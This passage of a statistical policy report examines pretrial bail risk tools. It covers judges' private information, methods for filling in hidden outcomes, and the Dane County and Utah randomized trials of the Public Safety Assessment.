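High-skill and low-skill judges differed most clearly in how they used information outside the score. Low-skill judges were 9 percentage points less likely to release someone with an out-of-state address, and high-skill judges were 3 points less likely, although the address is a weak predictor of risk. Low-skill judges also gave less weight than high-skill judges to a violent charge against an adult, which does predict misconduct.

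Low-skill judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they lowered their release rate for unrelated defendants by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. High-skill judges' release rates did not change. Across all judges, the extra detentions fell mainly on people the tool recommended releasing, and misconduct among released defendants hardly changed.

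Kleinberg and colleagues found that a "predicted judge", an algorithm that imitates judges' typical decisions, beat the real judges in New York. Angelova and colleagues repeated the comparison separately for low-skill and high-skill judges. The low-skill judges again did worse than the algorithm that imitated them, so whatever else influenced their decisions was mostly noise. The high-skill judges did better than their algorithm, which suggests that they had useful information that wasn't in the record.

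The high-skill judges may have known less than their results suggest. The researchers used the same outcomes to identify these judges and to measure their advantage, so some of that advantage is luck. Judges' results in the first half of the period did predict their results in the second half, but that shows only that differences between judges last. The best judges might still not beat the tool on new cases.

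The high-skill judges were also 9 percentage points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment and 13 points more likely to order supervision, while low-skill judges relied more on money bail. If treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, the high-skill judges may have made their defendants safer to release without being any better at predicting who was dangerous.

### A formal test for private information

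Whether a judge beats the tool and whether a judge knows something the tool doesn't are separate questions. A judge could notice a real threat in one case and give too much weight to addresses in a hundred others. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, propose a test for the second question alone. Its null hypothesis is that, among people with the same recorded data, the expert's decision is unrelated to the outcome. In the notation used for bail,

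P(Y = 1 | X, R = 1) = P(Y = 1 | X, R = 0)

where X is the record, R the release decision and Y the outcome if released. If the data contradict this equation, the expert is using information that no algorithm trained on X could supply, however sophisticated it is.

The test works as follows:

1. Pair up people whose records are identical or nearly so.
2. Count the expert's mistakes across all the pairs.
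3. In each pair, flip a coin to decide whether to swap the two decisions, and count the mistakes again.
4. Repeat the third step many times. If the real decisions almost always contain fewer mistakes than the shuffled ones, the expert was telling apart people who look the same on paper.

Alur and colleagues studied 3,617 emergency-room patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors decided whether to admit each patient, and a standard score based on nine facts, such as blood pressure and pulse, predicts who needs hospital care. The doctors admitted 86% of patients and made the right decision for 55% of all patients. Admitting only patients who scored above 7 would have been right 79% of the time but would have missed 27% of those who needed care, while the doctors missed about 1%.

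The doctors still knew something that the score did not capture. Among 500 pairs of patients with identical scores on all nine facts, the doctors admitted only one patient in 23 pairs where only one needed care. They admitted the right patient in 21 of those 23. Choosing by coin flip would do at least that well about three times in 100,000.

This was possible because hospitals learn what happens to patients whom doctors send home, and a different specialist decides on treatment for those they admit. In a bail court, when a judge releases one person in a matched pair and detains the other, the detained person's outcome is missing. A rare exception is a group of New York juveniles whom the city released although judges had ordered them detained. For this group, the judge's order predicted rearrest even after matching on records.

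A positive result is also harder to interpret when the decision changes the outcome, a possibility that Alur and colleagues set aside. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers, whose interventions are supposed to change what students do. In that setting, a link between an adviser's actions and students' later results is necessary but not sufficient to show that the adviser chose the right students.

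Validating a tool on released defendants relies on the same assumption as the null hypothesis, that released and detained people with the same record carry the same risk. The more accurately judges spot danger that the record omits, the less a validation study shows about the people they detain. In the mid-Atlantic city, most judges' extra information seems to have been noise, so released defendants should be a fair guide to detained ones with the same score.

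### Filling in outcomes where experts agree

None of this helps with people whom every judge detains. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose to fill that gap with the judges' own opinion:

1. Train a model to predict the human decision, which the records contain for every case.
2. Use it to find the cases in which experts almost never make the decision that reveals the outcome. In their experiments, "almost never" means a probability below 5%.
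3. For those cases, enter the outcome that the experts' decision implies. In a bail court, each near-certain detention would become a defendant who "would have" committed misconduct.
4. Train the risk tool on these entries together with the outcomes that someone actually observed.

The first step avoids the missing-outcome problem because judges make a decision about every defendant, including those whose outcomes are never observed. The tool then no longer has to extrapolate from released people to kinds of people missing from its data.

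De-Arteaga and colleagues tried the method on records from the Allegheny County child maltreatment hotline, using the first call about each of 47,305 children. The method made no difference to the model's overall accuracy, probably because workers rarely dismissed a type of call with near certainty. The researchers then altered the data so that no child in a screened-out call later went into care. The ordinary model gave high risk scores to calls that workers had correctly dismissed, and the new method fixed this. But the workers' dismissals were correct by construction, and the improvement showed up only on a test set that included the filled-in outcomes.

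A later version of *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) checks whether a predicted decision reflects the habits of many workers or of only one or two. The method improved precision for children whom workers considered at risk but whom the county never removed from home. The researchers say that workers may agree because they share a mistake or bias, and that the observed data alone can't rule this out.

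For bail, the assumption that defendants would be violent if judges agree to detain them fails in two ways. Judges may all be wrong, as New York's officials were about most of the patients they kept in maximum security. Judges may also assess the risk correctly and detain defendants they don't expect to commit a crime. For example, they may detain everyone accused of a certain offense because they consider a 20% chance of violence too high. Recording all of those defendants as violent would treat a 20% risk as a certainty.

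Suppose that 40 of the 150 flagged people in the invented court's jail belong to a group that judges always detain, and that 10 of the 40 would have a violent rearrest if released. The method records all 40 as violent. Adding the 150 flagged people who were released, 18 of whom had a violent rearrest, gives the flag an apparent PPV of 31% (58 of 190), while the true figure is 15% (28 of 190). A tool built this way would match the judges' decisions about the people they always detain, and its defenders could mistake that match for accuracy.

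### Patients after cardiac arrest

Doctors face a similar problem with patients who remain in a coma after cardiac arrest. If doctors expect no recovery, families usually agree to withdraw life support, and the patient dies without anyone learning whether they would have woken. A model trained to count these deaths as failures to recover mostly learns to predict which patients doctors will give up on.

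Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 such patients in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*. For 1,429 of them, the outcome was unknown because treatment was withdrawn or another fatal event, such as organ failure, occurred. Three to five specialists read a case summary for each of these patients and estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left the hospital alive if treatment had continued. Asking for a probability is better than inferring a yes or no from the original decision, and courts could ask judges for probabilities too.

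Two of the models had nearly the same AUC on patients with known outcomes, 0.882 and 0.884. On the hidden cases, the first differed from the specialists' estimates by an average of 41 percentage points and the second by 5. The second had learned from those estimates, which made its probabilities much worse for patients with known outcomes. Its mean squared error on those patients was 0.41, compared with 0.25 for giving everyone a 50% chance.

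Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, compared ten ways of filling in hidden patient outcomes. The resulting models all performed similarly on patients with known outcomes. But for 19.6% of the test patients with hidden outcomes, at least one model predicted no chance of recovery while another predicted a chance of more than 10%. A validation study limited to known outcomes could not have distinguished these models.

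Shen and colleagues don't treat the specialists' estimates as the truth, and a court shouldn't treat judges' estimates as the truth either. The specialists may share the pessimism of the doctors who withdrew treatment. Courts have an option that hospitals lack, because they can still release a defendant held in jail.

### The half of the dilemma that remains

The mid-Atlantic results are strong evidence against the claim that a risk tool is redundant because judges already know who is dangerous. They are much weaker evidence that a flag is accurate enough to justify detention. Even among released defendants, 71% of those flagged committed no misconduct of any kind.

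The same data allow a rough estimate for all flagged defendants, including those in jail. The extended lines give a misconduct rate of 14.7% for everyone and 13.8% for people whom the tool recommended releasing. Together, these rates imply that about 20% of all flagged defendants would have committed misconduct if released. The flag's likelihood ratio is then about 1.4, compared with 2.2 among released defendants.

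These estimates are imprecise. If the true overall rate were 15.7%, one standard error higher, the 20% would become 26%. But the estimates provide no evidence that the flag works better on detained people than its validation on released people indicates.

The evidence for the tool's recommendations to release is stronger. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the court observed how low-scoring people behaved, including the kinds whom other judges kept in jail. The 13.8% is an estimate for all 31,992 defendants whom the tool recommended releasing, slightly below the rate among those whom judges released.

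The tool ranked defendants by their risk of violence better than 94% of the judges did. But with a base rate of 3% and a likelihood ratio of 2.2, a flag would be right only about 6% of the time.

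## The randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin

In the mid-Atlantic city, judges saw a risk score in every case, so nobody could observe what they would have decided without one. Researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab made that comparison in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The court gave the judge the PSA's report in a randomly chosen half of cases and withheld it in the rest. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) calls it the first randomized trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect real judges' decisions. The PSA's funder, Arnold Ventures, also supported the research.

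### How the trial worked

People arrested in Dane County soon appear before a commissioner, a judicial officer whom this report calls a judge. The judge either accepts a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, or sets cash bail. The judge reads a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the lawyers sometimes describe the defendant's job, family and ties to the area.

A clerk numbered the cases as they came in. In even-numbered cases only, court staff gave the judge a printout with the PSA scores, the facts behind them and a recommendation about bail and supervision. The recommendation came from applying a local set of rules, the Decision Making Framework, to the scores.

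Cash bail is not the same as detention. Some defendants given cash bail pay it and go home, and some given signature bonds stay in jail because immigration authorities or another court want them held.

Imai and colleagues first analysed 1,891 people who entered the trial in its first year, following each for 12 months. They used only each person's first case, because the judge's decision in that case may affect whether the person is arrested again and so re-enters the trial. Jiang, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility*, developed a method for including the later arrests.

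### Effects on bail and misconduct

The counts in the table are from Imai and colleagues, and the intervals are calculated from them.

| | No report (943) | Report (948) | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% | −0.4 (−4.3 to 3.5) |
| Missed court | 29.3% | 29.7% | +0.5 (−3.6 to 4.6) |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% | −0.7 (−4.7 to 3.4) |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% | +1.1 (−1.0 to 3.2) |

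All of these differences could be due to chance. The missed-court row deserves the least weight, because the rate is 18% in a slightly updated version of the data.

The signature bond rate barely changed because two shifts canceled out. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) breaks the decisions down by the tool's recommendation. When the tool recommended cash bail, the judge set it in 43% of cases without the tool's report and 52% with the report. When the tool recommended a signature bond, the judge set cash bail in 15% of cases without the report and 11% with it. Overall, the report raised the judge's agreement with the tool by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0).

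The full trial had similar results. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that judges' decisions shifted modestly toward the recommendations when they had the report. Among defendants with a new-crime score of 5, for example, 45% got a signature bond when the judge had the report and 58% when the judge did not. But 28% of defendants in the report group committed a new crime, against 27% in the other group. The report also made no significant difference to missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or racial fairness.

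The county memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that, from January 3, 2020, staff would print the PSA report for all eligible defendants in custody. This ended the comparison group four years before the trial's final report.

### Why the outcomes stay hidden

Randomizing the report makes the two groups of defendants alike, but within each group the people who got cash bail may still differ from those who got signature bonds, because the judge chose who got which. The judge set cash bail for 238 people in the group without the report and 243 in the group with it, and nobody knows what they would have done on a signature bond.

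Randomization guarantees that, apart from chance, the same share of each group would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Researchers don't know that share, but because it is equal in both groups, they can work out several other things.

### Safe, preventable and risky defendants

Imai and colleagues classify defendants by what they would do under each decision.

| Type | On a signature bond | With cash bail |
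|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new crime | No new crime |
| Preventable | New crime | No new crime |
| Risky | New crime | New crime |

Risky defendants can exist because many people pay bail and go home. The table has no row for people who would commit a crime only if the judge set cash bail. Imai and colleagues assume there are none, although they acknowledge that the strain of raising bail money might push someone into crime.

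A helpful report should lead the judge to set cash bail for more preventable people and fewer safe ones. Nobody can identify every safe or preventable person, but under this assumption the records still show which way the judge moved:

- Anyone who got a signature bond and committed no crime must be safe. This group grew from 52.4% of cases without the report to 53.1% with it.
- Anyone who got cash bail and committed a crime must be risky. This group grew from 5.6% to 6.0%.
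- Only preventable people behave differently depending on the decision, so total crime falls only if more of them get cash bail. It fell from 28.0% to 27.3%.

The judge therefore moved in the desired direction for safe and preventable people, but each change is smaller than its standard error.

Estimating how many people are of each type requires the further assumption that U, the judge's unrecorded information, doesn't matter. Under that assumption, Imai and colleagues estimate that for missing court, 67% of defendants were safe, 13% were preventable with some amount of cash bail, and 20% were risky. For violence, they estimate that more than 90% were safe.

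The researchers tested the assumption by allowing for a correlation of up to 0.3 between the unrecorded influences on the judge and those on the defendant's behavior. The estimated effects of the report changed little, though they became less certain for women. The report may have made the judge more lenient toward women at every risk level and stricter toward higher-risk men, but these estimated effects were small and based on early data.

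### The judge, the judge with the tool, and the tool alone

Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid the assumption about U by asking a narrower question. They count two kinds of error: a signature bond for someone who then commits a crime, and cash bail for someone who would have behaved on a signature bond. The number of unnecessary cash bails is unknown in both groups, but the change between the groups can be calculated:

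1. The same share of each group would have behaved on a signature bond.
2. Each of these people got either a signature bond, in which case the records show that they behaved, or unnecessary cash bail.
3. If the report raised the visible part by 0.7 points, it must have lowered the hidden part by 0.7 points.

The share of cases in which a signature bond was followed by a new crime also fell, from 22.4% to 21.3%. By these counts, the report reduced total errors for new crime by 1.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 9-point reduction to a 5.5-point increase. For violent crime, errors rose by 2 points, with an interval from a 3-point reduction to a 7-point increase. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who also adjusted for defendants' characteristics, found no significant effect on errors for any outcome.

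This method assumes that the report affects defendants only through the bail decision. The assumption would fail if a high score led the judge to order more supervision, or if the lawyers, who also saw the report, treated clients differently because of it. The method also assumes that reading the report in some cases didn't change decisions in others. A judge who learned from hundreds of printouts how the PSA weighs a criminal record could apply this in every case, which would shrink the measured effect. Imai and colleagues found no sign that reports in earlier cases affected later decisions.

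The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, so it can only put bounds on how well the tool would perform by itself. The uncertainty comes from cases where the judge set cash bail but the tool recommended a signature bond. D'Amour points out that the trial's two groups together give tighter bounds than either one alone, because some outcomes that are unobserved in each group can be observed in the other.

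Rough bounds for violence can be calculated from the published counts alone. Without the report, 195 people got signature bonds although the tool recommended cash bail. At most 36 of them committed a violent crime, because only 36 of all the people with signature bonds did so. Following the tool would therefore have added at least 159 unnecessary cash bails. It would also have spared 89 people for whom the judge set cash bail. Even if all 89 of those bails were unnecessary, the tool would have imposed at least 70 more unnecessary cash bails than the judge among the 943 people, a difference of 7 percentage points.

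Ben-Michael and colleagues' bounds also show that the tool alone would have made significantly more errors than the judge when the outcome was violence, mostly through unnecessary cash bail. Llama 3, an open language model given the same facts, was also harsher than the judge.

Whether the extra cash bails are worth it depends on how bad an unnecessary cash bail is compared with a missed crime. If the two are equally bad, which is the benchmark Pollanen uses, cash bail makes sense only for someone with more than a 50% chance of committing the crime. For violence, Ben-Michael and colleagues prefer the judge to the tool whenever an unnecessary cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a missed crime, which corresponds to requiring a risk of at least 26% before setting cash bail. They found no ratio between 0.01 and 100 at which the tool was clearly better.

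These results differ from those of the mid-Atlantic study, in which the tool outperformed 90% of judges, partly because that study compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, while the judge set it for 25%. Some of the tool's extra errors therefore come from the cutoffs in the county's framework, and the same scores would have done better with higher cutoffs for cash bail.

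### What a null effect says about redundancy

The trial found that giving the judge the PSA report led to almost no change in misconduct. The PSA's recommendation differed from the judge's decision in 30% of cases without the report and in 24% with it, so the judge usually kept to the original view after reading the advice. The lack of change in misconduct therefore does not show that the judge already knew everything in the report.

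Judges could ignore the tool's recommendation because they have better information or out of habit. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate judges who either keep their recorded decision or adopt the recommendation. The simulation leaves defendants' outcomes unchanged, since nobody can observe what they would have done under another decision. It can therefore show how a trial's result depends on the judges' responses, but not whether ignoring the tool was wise.

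Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations for the null result. One is that the PSA did not classify risk well in Dane County, since missed-court rates rose only modestly with the score. This would support Pollanen's charge of inaccuracy but not of redundancy. However, the evidence comes only from people who spent at least a day out of jail, so, like any other validation study, it leaves out those who stayed in jail.

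Their other explanation is that bail itself made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not with cash bail. If so, even a perfect prediction could rarely prevent a crime. The report also left the number of days in jail unchanged, so it barely affected detention, the main way a bail decision prevents crime.

The trial was also too small to detect most realistic effects. The 1,891 cases are about 40% of those enrolled, which implies a total of about 4,700. A trial of that size could reliably detect a change in new crime of about 3.7 percentage points. Suppose cash bail would prevent a new crime by 5% of defendants, and the judge already sets it for a quarter of them without the tool. A perfect tool that the judge always followed would then reduce new crime by 3.75 points, just enough to detect. If a real tool changed one decision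 in 18 and a quarter of those changes prevented a crime, the reduction would be only 1.4 points, and a trial would need about 16,000 people in each group to detect it.

### Utah and the triage score

A related trial in four Utah counties gives better evidence on redundancy. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 9,855 first arrests there. Utah judges made the first bail decision from paper files, without a hearing. They released 18% of defendants without cash bail when they did not have the PSA report and 24% when they did.

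In the group without the report, the judges released 924 people this way. The PSA would have recommended against releasing 253 of them, and 17.4% of those 253 had a new arrest or citation within two years, compared with 9.8% of the other 671. The gap is 7.6 points (95% interval about 2 to 13). Unlike the judges in the Kentucky and mid-Atlantic studies, these judges had not seen the scores, so the PSA clearly added predictive information beyond their own decisions. But the result covers only people whom judges released.

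The Utah files also help estimate the risk of defendants who weren't released. The researchers obtained the same material the judges saw, including police affidavits, which they turned into data with a language model. This moves nearly all of U into X, making it much more plausible that defendants with the same file have the same risk whether or not the judge released them. But even complete files provide no evidence about the risk of any kind of defendant whom Utah judges never released.

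Unlike a risk score, the triage score would estimate what a person would do under each possible decision, and therefore whether bail would make a difference. It keeps the three types from Dane County but calls the risky type "hopeless", and it adds a fourth, "backlash", for people who would commit a crime only if the judge set cash bail. Two defendants with the same 20% risk on release could call for different decisions if bail would stop one from committing a crime but have no effect on the other.

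Someone must also decide how bad each result is, including how much to regret jailing a person who would have behaved. Imai and colleagues tried a range of these values. The worse they assumed cash bail to be, the more often judges with the report did better than judges without it, because the report made Utah's judges more lenient. The researchers have not yet built a triage score for any court.

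### Releasing people at random

A court could test the dilemma directly by releasing a random sample of the people its judges had decided to detain, some flagged and some not, and counting violent rearrests. If both groups had the same rate, the flag would add nothing to what judges already knew. A higher rate in the flagged group would mean that the flag does add information, and the flagged group's rate would be the flag's true PPV among the detained.

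The number of detainees the court would need to release, and the number of violent rearrests that would follow, depend on the true risks. In one version of the invented court, 26% of flagged detainees and 4% of unflagged ones would have a violent rearrest if released. Releasing about 40 of each would probably be enough to show the difference, and about 12 of the 80 would have a violent rearrest. If the true risks were 12% and 8%, the court would need to release about 880 of each, and about 175 of the 1,760 would have a violent rearrest.

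The ethical objection is that those victims never agreed to take part. A judge would have found each defendant too dangerous to release, and the court would then release some of them by lottery. Federal law requires detention after such a finding, so a lottery would probably be illegal without new legislation. Defendants left in jail could also ask why the court needed to hold them if it was willing to release half the group at random.

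The opposing argument is that detention also harms people, though less visibly. In the first version above, 74% of the flagged detainees and 96% of the unflagged ones would not be rearrested for a violent offence if released, and a court that never runs the experiment keeps jailing people like them. The experiment would not add anyone to the jail, since those not chosen for release by the lottery would have been there anyway. This argument is serious, but it is easier to accept for unflagged detainees, whose risk is probably low, than for flagged ones.

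A limited version could start with people in jail only because they can't pay a small bail. By setting the amount, the judge has already accepted the release of anyone who pays. A charity that could afford bail for only some of them could choose by lottery, and the outcomes of those released would show how risky this group is. The lottery would reveal little about people whom judges detain because they consider them dangerous.

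Randomizing advice, as in Dane County, is milder still, and Ben-Michael and colleagues recommend it for settings where a human must make the final decision. Among people for whom the tool recommended a signature bond, giving judges the report reduced the share assigned cash bail from 15% to 11%. That is about 21 of the 613 such people in the report group, who in effect got signature bonds by chance. No judge had to release anyone against their own judgment, but this also means the method never leads to the release of defendants whom a judge would detain whatever the report recommended.
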